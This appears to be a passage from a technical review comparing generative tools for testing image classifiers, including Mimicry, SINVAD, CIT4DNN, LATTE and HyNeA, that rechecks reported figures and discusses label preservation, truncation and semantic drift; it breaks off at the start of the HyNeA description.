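Several statements in the 2024 preprint don't match its table of results. Maryam and colleagues write that diffusion models preserved up to "32×" more labels than GANs on CIFAR-10 at the high step. The counts are 37 and 5, so the ratio is 7.4, and 32 is the difference. They also say GANs produced up to "7×" more label-preserving tests than other models on the simpler datasets. On SVHN, the GAN had 15 and the VAE had 8, a difference of 7 and a ratio of less than two. The largest ratio in the GANs' favour on these datasets at the high step is 3.75, against the diffusion model on SVHN. Finally, they name the VAE as the worst model for finding failures at the high step, with 96.97%, but that is the GAN's result on MNIST.

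The table is the better source in each case. Its percentages match its counts, except for one that is off by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the "32×" and "7×" are easy to explain as differences written as ratios. The corrections don't change which generator came first, but they make diffusion's lead on CIFAR-10 much smaller than it appears in the prose.

Maryam and colleagues write that GANs gave the worst label preservation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is true in all six settings when label preservation is measured as a percentage of valid failures. It is misleading about the number of usable tests, because the GAN produced more of them than the VAE in five of the six settings.

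Later material also contains some errors. The slides for the 2025 conference talk say that at most 15% of SVHN failures are valid and keep their label. The highest share was 23%, for the diffusion model at the low step, while 15 was the highest number of usable tests from 100 seeds. The slides also describe diffusion models as ten times slower than VAEs at making an image, and in their 2026 article on GIFTbench, Maryam and colleagues repeat that they are up to ten times slower than the alternatives. The timings in that article put the gap at between 94 times, against BigGAN on ImageNet, and about 3,600 times, against the VAE on MNIST.

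## 2024 to 2026: style-based GANs against an earlier VAE tool

The GANs in the 2024 benchmark were BigGAN and a small DCGAN. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) built a tool called Mimicry on StyleGAN, which gives a tester more control over what changes in an image. They compared Mimicry with SINVAD, the VAE tool from 2020, and with DeepJanus, which has no generative model. On four of five datasets, people recognised more of Mimicry's images than SINVAD's, by 18 to 21 percentage points, and the two tools tied on ImageNet. Mimicry also uses a different search method, so the improvement can't be attributed to StyleGAN alone.

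### What StyleGAN adds

An ordinary GAN feeds its latent vector straight into the network that draws the image. StyleGAN first passes the vector through a mapping network, which turns it into a code *w* with a separate part for each layer of the drawing network. In StyleGAN2, the version Mimicry mostly uses, the first three parts tend to control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control little besides colour. If a tester replaces the last parts of a blue car's code with those from a white truck's code, the car should change colour but keep its shape.

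Mimicry begins by sampling an image of a chosen class, and draws again if the classifier already gets it wrong. It then checks which class the classifier ranks second. For a 5, that might be 6. The tool samples a 6 from the same StyleGAN and blends the two codes, layer by layer:

$$w'_l = \kappa_l\, w_{0,l} + (1-\kappa_l)\, w_{g,l}$$

Here *w*<sub>0</sub> is the code of the 5, *w*<sub>g</sub> is the code of the 6, and κ<sub>l</sub> is the weight for layer *l*. If one number in the code is 1.0 for the 5 and −1.0 for the 6, a weight of 0.9 gives 0.8 and a weight of 0.3 gives −0.4. An evolutionary search, which needs only the classifier's outputs, tries many sets of weights and favours those that leave the classifier evenly split between the two classes.

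Weißl and colleagues call this a *targeted* search because it aims for one particular class, whereas SINVAD adds random noise and accepts any new class that results. Ideally, Mimicry produces an image that scores 0.5 for "5" and 0.5 for "6".

### What people saw

The tested classifiers were WideResNets, a standard design. Mimicry sampled its own seeds, while the other two tools started from randomly chosen dataset images. DeepJanus can't handle CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

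The first three columns of figures below appear to be percentages of all ratings. The last column, calculated from them, gives the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

| Dataset | Tool | Valid | Seen as the original class | Seen as the target class | Label kept, of valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 97% | 46% | 42% | 48% |
| | SINVAD | 79% | 36% | 27% | 46% |
| | *DeepJanus* | 83% | 69% | 9% | 83% |
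| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 94% | 42% | 28% | 44% |
| | SINVAD | 76% | 27% | 21% | 36% |
| | *DeepJanus* | 82% | 27% | 21% | 33% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 87% | 24% | 33% | 28% |
| | SINVAD | 67% | 13% | 23% | 20% |
| | *DeepJanus* | 79% | 33% | 8% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 80% | 47% | 9% | 59% |
| | SINVAD | 59% | 26% | 12% | 43% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 71% | 19% | 6% | 26% |
| | SINVAD | 71% | 24% | 6% | 34% |

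In the journal version of the article, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) report that Mimicry's validity rate is up to 36% higher than the other tools'. This is a relative difference, and it matches the CIFAR-10 results, where Mimicry's rate is 80% and SINVAD's is 59%, a gap of 21 percentage points.

Mimicry's advantage in label preservation is smaller and less consistent. Among the MNIST images that people recognised, the two generative tools kept the label about equally often. Mimicry led by about 8 points on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN and by 15 on CIFAR-10, but trailed by 8 on ImageNet. DeepJanus, which only bends the strokes of an existing digit, kept the label more often than either on MNIST and SVHN.

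Mimicry's MNIST result is excellent for somebody who wants images on the border between two classes, because people divided almost evenly between the original class and the target. However, more than half of the images are unusable for somebody who wants errors to fix. Some of the rest may not be errors at all, since the classifier may still score the correct class slightly higher for an image on the border.

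SINVAD does worse here than in Riccio and Tonella's study, where people accepted all of its MNIST images. On SVHN, the difference disappears if the images that divided Riccio and Tonella's raters count as invalid. On MNIST, the same correction lowers the earlier figure only to 96%, still well above 79%. The earlier study also used a different classifier and only 5s as seeds, so the same tool can score quite differently under different test conditions.

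### Distance, variety and time

Weißl and colleagues show how close each tool came to the decision boundary in charts rather than in a table. Mimicry came significantly closer overall, especially on the more complex datasets, and up to 25 times closer according to the journal version. This fits the tools' objectives, since Mimicry's search directly rewards an even split between two classes, while SINVAD's rewards staying near the seed once the label has changed.

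Weißl and colleagues measured diversity mainly by label coverage, the share of possible wrong labels that a tool's images reach. In an earlier version of the study, Mimicry's coverage was 64% on MNIST, 74% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on SVHN, against 49%, 72% and 23% for DeepJanus. Mimicry again had better coverage in the later comparison, which includes SINVAD. But they warn that high coverage can be a sign of poor control, because a 7 can plausibly shade into a 1 but probably not into an 8, so a tool that reaches every label from every digit must be making some odd images. Label coverage also doesn't measure whether the images look different from one another.

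Mimicry is much slower than SINVAD. For 15,000 iterations, it took 79 seconds on MNIST and 413 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 3.3 and 7.8 seconds for SINVAD. The extra time is small compared with the hours that the benchmark's diffusion models needed.

### Generator or search?

Mimicry differs from SINVAD in its generator, search, seeds and use of class labels. Weißl and colleagues attribute the difference in results mostly to Mimicry's layered latent code, and say that tools with a single entangled latent vector often just blur the original image. Several details in their results suggest that the latent code is only part of the explanation.

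Mimicry's lead in validity over SINVAD was 18 points on MNIST and 21 on CIFAR-10. If the VAE's blur were the main cause, the lead should be small on MNIST and large on CIFAR-10, because a plain VAE copies MNIST digits almost perfectly and CIFAR-10 photographs badly. Model size doesn't explain the lead, at least on CIFAR-10, where SINVAD's VAE had 83 million trainable parameters and Mimicry's StyleGAN had 20 million.

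A likelier cause on the digits is that Mimicry mixes two codes that each make a convincing image, so the mixture has a good chance of making one too. SINVAD's random noise lacks this safeguard. A tester could blend two encoded images in a VAE's latent space just as easily, and comparing that method with Mimicry would be much more informative about the generators.

SINVAD's results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are harder to interpret because its search hardly ran. The tool shrinks its random changes when it can't satisfy its conditions, and eventually stops. On these two datasets, it stopped after the minimum number of iterations. Its final images there may be little more than blurred copies of the seeds, which would explain the tie on ImageNet. Weißl and colleagues similarly argue that a blurred photograph at 128 × 128 pixels still has enough detail for people to identify the original object,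 whereas Mimicry's mixture of two classes may be an object nobody has seen before.

The project page for *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* also attributes the blur to how SINVAD changes images. But a VAE blurs a detailed photograph just by reconstructing it, before any search begins. Showing raters the unaltered reconstructions would separate the two causes.

The effect of targeting is also hard to isolate. If it worked as intended, people who recognised an image should usually have seen either the original class or the target. They saw one of the two in 91% of Mimicry's valid MNIST images and 79% of SINVAD's. Mimicry also led by 6 to 11 points on the next three datasets, but on ImageNet it scored 35% against SINVAD's 43%. Targeting may therefore help somewhat on simpler images. According to the project page, Mimicry can run without a target, so the effect would be easy to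 test directly.

Conditioning probably contributes less in Mimicry than it did for the GANs in earlier studies, where the class label stayed fixed throughout the search. Mimicry's StyleGAN feeds the class through the mapping network, which makes it part of the code, so blending the codes of a 5 and a 6 also blends their classes.

The gap also can't count against autoencoders in general, since Duan and colleagues later outperformed Mimicry with a tool built on a VQ-VAE.

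### The same kind of generator with another search

Better evidence about the search comes from studies that kept StyleGAN and changed how the tool used it. The earlier version of Mimicry swapped whole layers between two images instead of blending them, and its preferred results had to stay very similar to the seed. Two of the researchers had inspected the seeds and kept only those whose class they agreed on. Then 17 people judged 144 images.

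| | Mimicry, earlier: valid | Label kept | Mimicry, later: valid | Seen as the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 95% | 97% | 46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78% | 69% | 94% | 42% |
| SVHN | 94% | 70% | 87% | 24% |

On MNIST, validity barely changed, but the share of images that people gave the original label fell by half. Different raters and classifiers must account for some of this drop, because DeepJanus's figure also fell, from 91% to 69%, but Mimicry's fell by 49 points, more than twice as much. The rest probably comes from the change of aim. The earlier tool looked for the first wrong answer near the seed, while the later one looks for an even split and doesn't limit how far the image may change.

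The layers that the earlier version changed support this explanation. When the classifier was less than fully confident about a seed, the tool often changed only the finest layers. Changing these has little effect on shape, so it can fool a classifier without turning one digit into another. When the classifier was fully confident, the tool had to change middle layers as well, and its success rate fell from about 97% to 55%. The tool also had no runner-up class to guide it in those cases.

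*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) limits the changes further. Its tool, Detect, works on an even more detailed StyleGAN code, made up of 9,088 numbers called channels. Detect measures how strongly each channel affects the classifier's output, keeps only the few most influential channels in each layer, and changes them one at a time. One channel might add glasses to a face, and another might raise the eyebrows. If raising the eyebrows alone changes the classifier's answer about glasses, the developer learns that the network is wrongly relying on eyebrows, which a random mixture of changes would not reveal.

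A simplified version of Detect was compared with Mimicry on 50 seeds per task. Similarity to the seed has a maximum of 1, and a smaller boundary distance is better.

| Task | Similarity to seed: Detect | Mimicry | Distance to boundary: Detect | Mimicry | Seconds: Detect | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses on faces | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 1.3 | 97 |
| Gender of faces | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 96 |
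| Cars | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 3.2 | 51 |
| Dog breeds | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 3.7 | 12 |

Detect changed the images far less than Mimicry on every task. It came 50 times closer to the boundary on glasses, where one local feature decides the answer, but Mimicry came closer on cars, and there was no clear winner on dogs. So the choice of search can also make a large difference, like the 25-fold one between Mimicry and the older tools, although the tasks and scales differ too much to compare the two ratios directly. Detect's speed depends partly on access to the classifier's gradients, which Mimicry doesn't need. None of these scores measures whether people would accept the images. A test image that closely resembles its seed has probably kept the seed's label, but it will also be bad if the seed is bad.

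### Truncation: one setting within one GAN

Chen and colleagues also improved Detect's images with truncation, the setting described earlier that moves each code towards the average one. If one number in the code averages 0.2 and is 1.7 for a particular image, then ψ = 0.6 keeps 60% of the difference and gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every code becomes the average. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that at ψ = 0 a StyleGAN trained on photographs of people draws a sort of average face. They explain that a generator has trouble learning to draw unusual images well because they are rare in the training data, and moving towards the average avoids them.

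Merabishvili and colleagues measured how much this affects tests. They used StyleGAN2 generators and classifiers from the work on Mimicry, and tried six values of ψ on three datasets. For each seed, the tool truncated the codes of the original and a rival class, then searched for the smallest amount of blending that changed the classifier's prediction. It rejected images that no longer closely resembled the starting image and continued until it had 25 failures for each setting.

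Two assessors saw each image with its original class and answered yes or no to "Is this image a valid example of this class?" They discussed disagreements until they agreed. A yes means that the image is valid and has kept its label. Since the classifier's prediction had already changed, every accepted image is a usable test.

The table gives the percentage of the 25 images that the assessors accepted, with the average perceptual distance between accepted images (LPIPS) in brackets.

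| Setting | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation (ψ = 1.0) | 44% (0.194) | 92% (0.240) | 52% (0.424) |
| ψ = 0.9 | 48% (0.224) | 96% (0.236) | 52% (0.404) |
| ψ = 0.8 | 64% (0.215) | 100% (0.173) | 64% (0.400) |
| ψ = 0.7 | 56% (0.190) | 100% (0.203) | 60% (0.406) |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80% (0.152) | 96% (0.166) | 68% (0.383) |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68% (0.143) | 100% (0.170) | 64% (0.338) |
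| ψ chosen for each seed | 60% (0.252) | 88% (0.214) | 52% (0.421) |
| Truncation alone, no blending | 76% (0.156) | 100% (0.227) | 64% (0.386) |

When ψ was lowered from 1.0 to 0.6, acceptance rose by 36 points on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, while diversity fell by 22% and 10%, respectively. On Fashion-MNIST there was almost no room for improvement.

With 25 images per setting, each image accounts for four percentage points. The rise on MNIST, from 11 images to 20, is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test), although this p-value overstates the evidence because 0.6 was the best of six values of ψ. Pooling the two highest values of ψ and the two lowest reduces this bias, and gives 23 of 50 images for the highest and 37 of 50 for the lowest. The rise on CIFAR-10, from 13 images to 17, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.39).

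Merabishvili and colleagues also report a "fault rate", which they define as the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong. By that definition it would always be 100%, because the tool saves only images that have changed the classifier's answer. The figures in their table are the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds, so they are yields. Without truncation, 504 MNIST seeds produced 11 usable tests, or 2.2 per 100. At ψ = 0.6 the yield was 4.4 per 100. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 4.7 to 10.8. The best GAN result on MNIST in the 2024 benchmark was 42 per 100, but that search didn't require an image to stay so close to its seed.

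Choosing ψ separately for each seed worked well on MNIST. If a seed would otherwise have been rejected, the tool lowered ψ step by step until the seed passed its checks. It needed only 161 seeds to produce 25 failures. The assessors accepted 15 of these, 12 of which came from seeds rescued by lowering ψ. The accepted images were more varied than with any fixed value. On CIFAR-10 the method offered no clear benefit.

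The simplest method did no blending and only lowered ψ until the classifier changed its answer. On Fashion-MNIST it produced 25 failures from 93 seeds, and the assessors accepted all of them, a yield of 27 per 100 seeds. It's odd that making an image more typical should cause an error, but one MNIST example suggests a reason. At ψ = 1.0 the image was unrecognisable, and the classifier happened to give it the requested label. At 0.55 people could read the image, but the classifier got it wrong.

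### A setting against a change of family

Truncation has a larger effect on MNIST than most of the differences between VAEs and GANs that earlier studies found. In the benchmark's high-step results, 36% of the VAE's MNIST failures were usable, compared with 44% of the GAN's. Lowering the truncation parameter ψ within a single StyleGAN raised the equivalent figure from 44% to 80%. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark's VAE and GAN were 3 points apart, and truncation was associated with a 16-point rise, though that rise is less certain. The benchmark's diffusion model beat its GAN on CIFAR-10 by 35 points, a larger difference than the rise associated with truncation.

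These comparisons are approximate, because the benchmark's raters picked a class from a list, while the two assessors saw the expected class and only had to agree or disagree. People are probably more lenient with the second kind of question. But the assessors answered the same question at every value of ψ, so this leniency can't explain why acceptance rose.

A study that compares a truncated GAN with an untuned VAE may therefore measure the effect of tuning more than the difference between the model families. A tester could tune a VAE in the same way. Its training pulls latent vectors towards zero, so multiplying a vector by 0.6 would be closely equivalent to truncation. Merabishvili and colleagues suggest that guidance plays a similar role in diffusion models, and the same procedure of trying several values and having people check a small sample would work for all three families.

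## 2024 to 2026: stronger autoencoders reopen the question

The VAEs that lost to GANs in earlier comparisons were mostly simple ones. Two newer tools use stronger autoencoders, an improved VAE in CIT4DNN (2024) and a VQ-VAE in LATTE (2026). In its developers' tests, LATTE caused more failures than the StyleGAN tool Mimicry, so autoencoders may not be at a disadvantage. But nobody checked whether LATTE's images keep their labels, and its lead over Mimicry is small enough that images with changed labels could account for it.

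### CIT4DNN: covering the latent space

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) is designed to cover a VAE's latent space evenly instead of searching it for errors. The idea comes from ordinary software testing. A program with many settings has too many combinations to try them all, so testers make sure that every combination of two or three settings appears in at least one test. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) proposed treating latent numbers as the settings. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa) then used this approach to measure how much of the latent space an existing test set covers, and *CIT4DNN* also generates the tests.

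The tool divides the range of each latent number into intervals that are equally likely under a standard bell curve. With four intervals, for example, the cuts fall at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Dola and colleagues mostly used 20 intervals. Their best MNIST VAE has nine useful latent numbers, which gives 20<sup>9</sup>, or 512 billion, ways to choose one interval for each. Covering every combination of three numbers is far cheaper:

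$$\binom{9}{3} \times 20^3 = 84 \times 8{,}000 = 672{,}000$$

Each image covers 84 of these combinations, so at least 8,000 images are needed. CIT4DNN used about 14,700. For each image, it picks a random value within each chosen interval and decodes the resulting vector.

The tool can also target rare images. A random vector of nine numbers typically has a length of about 3, and very few are much shorter or longer. CIT4DNN can be limited to vectors whose lengths are so unusual that only about one random vector in 10,000 has them.

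These images don't start from a seed, so they have no expected label. Dola and colleagues therefore gave every image to two classifiers and counted a failure when the two disagreed.

### Three kinds of VAE and no GAN

CIT4DNN should work with any good generator whose latent numbers follow a bell curve, but Dola and colleagues tried it only with VAEs. The first was a basic one. The second estimated the best balance between reconstruction error and the Kullback-Leibler term instead of leaving it fixed. The third added a second training stage, which brings the encoded images closer to the bell curve.

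They scored random images from each VAE on coverage and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Coverage is the share of real test images that have at least one generated image nearby, as measured by a pretrained image network. FID compares the overall statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. The table gives coverage, with FID in brackets.

| Dataset | Basic VAE | Balanced | Balanced, two stages |
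|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.145 (89) | 0.756 (44) | 0.751 (43) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.322 (161) | 0.518 (105) | 0.574 (92) |
| SVHN | 0.452 (137) | 0.742 (49) | 0.769 (62) |
| TaxiNet (airport runways) | 0.003 (379) | 0.807 (68) | 0.897 (43) |
| Udacity (simulated roads) | 0.059 (154) | 0.183 (139) | 0.274 (120) |

On MNIST, correcting the balance increased coverage fivefold. A comparison that used only the basic model would have made VAEs look much worse than they can be. But the scores are for images decoded from random vectors, so they matter more for CIT4DNN than for tools that start by encoding a real image.

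Dola and colleagues chose the two-stage VAE and found that CIT4DNN's tests scored about as well as random samples from that VAE. They judged whether the images looked right by inspecting samples themselves.

### Results against SINVAD

SINVAD ran for five hours on each dataset. On MNIST, it found 842 images on which the two classifiers disagreed, while CIT4DNN found 671 in a single pass. A second pass, which reuses the same list of combinations with its columns shuffled, raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339. The two passes together took 50 seconds. On the other two datasets, CIT4DNN found more failures than SINVAD even with one pass.

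CIT4DNN also covered five times as many combinations of latent intervals as SINVAD. Coverage is a poor measure for comparing the tools, because CIT4DNN is designed to cover every possible combination. In its introduction, *CIT4DNN* reports larger advantages, nine times the coverage and 6.5 times the faults, but does not explain how they relate to the detailed results.

A fairer test measured diversity by features that people can interpret, such as a digit's slant and brightness. It compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, which has no generative model and varies such features directly. CIT4DNN's ordinary and rare images together covered more of the possible feature combinations and took under two minutes to generate, while DeepHyperion-CS took an hour.

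The classifiers disagreed more often on rare images. The rate rose from 5% for ordinary images to 20% for the rarest on MNIST, from 19% to 25% on SVHN, and from 24% to 27% on Fashion-MNIST. Classifiers may well be worse at unusual images, but the VAE also had little training in generating them. Dola and colleagues measured realism only for the ordinary images, and they expect vectors whose length is too far from typical to produce images unlike the training data.

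### LATTE: part of the way towards another class

LATTE, the tool that Duan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, doesn't use a step-by-step search. It takes a real image and a second image from another class, called an anchor, and moves the seed's code a fixed part of the way towards the anchor's. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, give the formula for an earlier version of the tool, called ARGUS:

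$$z' = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{seed}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{anchor}}$$

LATTE goes three tenths of the way by default, so λ is 0.3.

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the original VQ-VAE. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of short vectors, and its decoder receives only the nearest entry in a codebook to each vector. The codebook had 512 entries in the paper's experiments on photographs.

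Suppose that the seed is a 9, the anchor is a 4, and each vector in the grid has two numbers. At one position, the seed has (1.0, 0.2) and the anchor has (−1.0, 1.2). Moving three tenths of the way gives

$$0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times (-1.0) = 0.4 \qquad 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 1.2 = 0.5$$

If the two nearest codebook entries are A = (0.9, 0.1) and B = (0.2, 0.7), the squared distance from (0.4, 0.5) is 0.41 to A and 0.08 to B, so the vector becomes B. The unaltered seed would have become A, so the image changes here. At other positions, the move may be too small to reach a new entry, and the code stays the same. LATTE decodes the finished grid, and the classifier labels the result.

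The codebook limits the decoder to vectors used in training, but the combination of vectors may be new. To make images from scratch, van den Oord and colleagues trained a second network to learn which vectors occur together. LATTE has no such network and relies on staying close to a real image.

### More failures than the GAN tool

Duan and colleagues tested LATTE, SINVAD and Mimicry on 100 correctly classified seeds, with a limit of 10,000 images per seed. The counts below, averaged over ten runs, appear to be failures per 10,000 images. The time to make and test 10,000 images is in brackets.

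| Dataset | Classifier | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-4 | 322 (11.8 s) | 2,451 (38.3 s) | **2,982** (8.7 s) |
| | LeNet-5 | 298 (11.4 s) | 2,314 (39.4 s) | **2,875** (8.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 684 (13.5 s) | 4,287 (41.8 s) | **5,513** (9.6 s) |
| | ResNet18 | 612 (13.1 s) | 4,062 (39.2 s) | **4,802** (9.1 s) |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 942 (68.4 s) | 5,614 (214.3 s) | **6,137** (53.7 s) |
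| | ResNet50 | 815 (72.3 s) | 5,429 (198.4 s) | **6,284** (51.3 s) |

LATTE produced at least six times as many failures as SINVAD and 9% to 29% more than Mimicry. It was also the fastest, because it doesn't need the classifier's output for one image before generating the next and can decode images in large batches.

LATTE and Mimicry are almost equal when seeds are counted instead of images. LATTE found at least one failure for every seed, Mimicry for 98% or 99% of them, and SINVAD for 29% to 44%. Counting images favors LATTE, which makes many tests from each seed by design. Mimicry is designed to generate images near the border between two classes, so some of them may not count as failures.

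LATTE also provoked the most distinct wrong labels per seed, though Duan and colleagues show this only in a chart. This is as expected, since LATTE draws its anchors evenly from all the other classes. With ARGUS, the average MNIST seed led to 7.5 wrong labels on LeNet-4 and 8.6 on LeNet-5, out of a possible nine. Weißl and colleagues warn that such wide coverage can mean odd-looking images, and this applies here too.

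Duan and colleagues acknowledge that these results compare whole tools. LATTE differs from Mimicry in its generator, its goal and how it chooses changes. Duan and colleagues say all three tools used the same seeds, but they don't explain how Mimicry, whose StyleGAN has no encoder, started from real images.

### Figures that don't agree

LATTE's table gives 2,875 failures for LeNet-5, but a later passage in the paper gives over 4,300 for the same setting. The higher figure probably comes from the earlier work, ARGUS, which had a failure rate of 43.75% on LeNet-5, or 4,375 per 10,000. LATTE found 24% more failures than Mimicry by the lower figure and 89% more by the higher.

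The other match is harder to explain. ARGUS's failure rates were 55.13% and 48.02% on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 61.37% and 62.84% on the two ImageNet classifiers. LATTE's four counts have the same digits, yet ARGUS used ten seeds instead of 100, only 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a ResNet18 that was 85.24% accurate instead of 88.31%. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree on every digit four times, which suggests that the later table repeats the earlier results. If so, LATTE and Mimicry were not tested under the same conditions on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the MNIST comparison is more reliable.

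### Whether the 9 is still a 9

The lack of label checks is a particular concern for LATTE because any changed prediction counts as a failure. Moving towards another class is a known way to make images that have no single correct label.

For *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella built a tool to generate ambiguous images. They trained a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, because in an ordinary VAE's latent space the line from a 0 to a 7 can pass through the 4s. They then generated images from the region between the two classes. Even classifiers trained on similar images picked the likelier digit only 53% of the time, although it was among their top two choices 98% of the time.

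LATTE stops three tenths of the way, so more of its images should keep their labels. But some seeds are already close to another class, and going three tenths of the way may move them into it. A 0 that became a clear 4 on its way to a 7 would still count as a failure.

LATTE's lead over SINVAD could survive a heavy loss of labels. On LeNet-4, LATTE would produce more usable tests unless its failures were usable less than 11% as often as SINVAD's. Its lead over Mimicry is much less secure. If half of Mimicry's failures were usable, LATTE would need

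$$0.5 \times \frac{2{,}451}{2{,}982} \approx 41\%$$

of its own to be usable to match it on LeNet-4, and 46% on VGG19. Differences in label preservation between tools have often been larger than that.

Some of LATTE's failures may also come from reconstruction alone, since it compares the classifier's prediction on the decoded image with its prediction on the original. On VGG19, ARGUS changed 38% of predictions at λ = 0.1 and 46% at λ = 0.2. Extending a straight line through those points gives 30% at λ = 0, where the seed hasn't moved. The real curve may bend, and VGG19 may already have mislabelled some of ARGUS's seeds, but decoding the unmoved seeds would have been an easy way to measure the effect of reconstruction alone.

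Duan and colleagues also compared pairs of classifiers, as the CIT4DNN study did. This method needs no expected label, because if two classifiers disagree about an image with one correct label, at least one must be wrong. The table gives disagreements per 10,000 images. The last column gives the maximum possible for real test images, which is the sum of the two classifiers' error rates.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE | Real images, at most |
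|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | **2,756** | 229 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | **4,726** | 1,418 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | **4,991** | 826 |

LATTE's lead is large, and the disagreements it found involved a wider range of class pairs even when Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures. These results are better evidence that the tool finds weaknesses than the single-classifier counts are. Ambiguous images remain a problem, though, because two good classifiers may easily disagree about an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 without either being clearly wrong.

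### Semantic drift

Instead of asking people about labels, Duan and colleagues measured how far each image had moved from its seed. They used DINOv2, an image network that learned from unlabelled pictures. If φ(x) is the list of features that DINOv2 extracts from an image, the semantic drift is

$$1 - \frac{\varphi(x_{\text{seed}})\cdot\varphi(x_{\text{new}})}{\lVert\varphi(x_{\text{seed}})\rVert\,\lVert\varphi(x_{\text{new}})\rVert}$$

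which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction.

| Dataset | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.135 | 0.159 | **0.112** |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.142 | **0.103** |
| ImageNet | 0.093 | 0.114 | **0.066** |

DINOv2 is a sensible choice. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) cites evidence that DINOv2's features agree better with human judgment of generated images than those of Inception, the older network behind FID. LATTE's images also had the lowest drift on all three datasets, so its extra failures didn't come simply from moving further from the seeds.

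But drift, like pixel distance, doesn't show whether a label has changed. Mimicry's drift on MNIST was only 0.159, yet in its developers' study people gave the original label to fewer than half of its MNIST images. The two studies used different classifiers, but LATTE's drift of 0.112 is too close to 0.159 to be reassuring.

The drift scores are also hard to interpret without reference points. When LATTE went halfway to the anchor, its drift on LeNet-5 rose to about 0.29, so even a digit that is half something else scores fairly low. Measuring the drift between two real 9s, and between a real 9 and a real 4, would show how large a drift of 0.112 is. Duan and colleagues chose to go three tenths of the way because the number of failures levelled off at about there while drift kept rising.

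The only human ratings come from the ARGUS study. Ten students rated images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 for similarity to the seed, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). ARGUS's images averaged above 3 even at λ = 0.3, while those from the four rival tools, none of which had a generative model, mostly scored below 2. This makes it less likely that many of ARGUS's images lost their seed's label. However, each setting had only ten images per dataset, and nobody asked the students which class they saw.

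### Plain VAE against VQ-VAE

In another experiment, Duan and colleagues changed only LATTE's generator, replacing its VQ-VAE with a plain VAE of matching size and training. They compared the plain VAE with VQ-VAEs that had codebooks of 128, 256 and 512 entries. All three VQ-VAEs had better FID and Density scores. Density measures how often generated images fall close to real ones.

They didn't count failures in this experiment or show the images to people, so it gives little evidence about which model makes better tests. Density can be a particularly poor guide. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports a Density of 2.06 for ACGAN, an early GAN, and 0.70 for StyleGAN2-ADA, both on CIFAR-10 with DINOv2 features. But when people tried to tell real images from generated ones, they were wrong 39% of the time with StyleGAN2-ADA and only 15% of the time with ACGAN.

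The ARGUS study does report failures for a similar swap, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and λ = 0.2. ARGUS trains its VQ-VAE against two discriminators, one for the codes and one for the images. The study also tested a version without them.

| Version | Failures | Squared pixel difference from seed | Wrong labels per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ARGUS | 39.96% | 0.0076 | 6.1 |
| Plain VAE instead of VQ-VAE | 32.28% | 0.0243 | 6.0 |
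| No discriminators | 36.94% | 0.0301 | 6.1 |

The VQ-VAE led to more failures than the plain VAE while keeping the images closer to their seeds. Extra blur should lower the failure count, so the gain is probably not a side effect of poor reconstruction. However, the experiment covers only ten seeds and one classifier, and the failure count again includes any images that no longer match their labels.

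A codebook does not improve a VAE in every respect. When van den Oord and colleagues trained a plain VAE and a VQ-VAE with the same basic design on CIFAR-10, the plain VAE fitted the data slightly better, at 4.51 bits per pixel value compared with 4.67 (lower is better).

The discriminators, which come from GANs, also helped. The full version of ARGUS is therefore a hybrid of the two families, and its results can't be credited to autoencoders alone.

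## 2026: diffusion tools measured against GAN and VAE tools

In January 2026, Weissl and colleagues introduced HyNeA, a test generator that steers a diffusion model. They compared it with Mimicry, the StyleGAN tool, and with GIFTbench, the packaged version of the 2024 benchmark's search. HyNeA's images kept their labels far more often than the other tools' images did. But HyNeA follows the classifier's gradients, which the other two don't use, so some of its advantage probably comes from a better search. The comparison includes no VAE tool, because Weissl and colleagues consider VAEs too limited for complex images.

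### How HyNeA works

HyNeA leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a second network to it. The design comes from ControlNet, a widely used method of guiding diffusion models with outlines or poses. At each layer, the added network contributes a correction:

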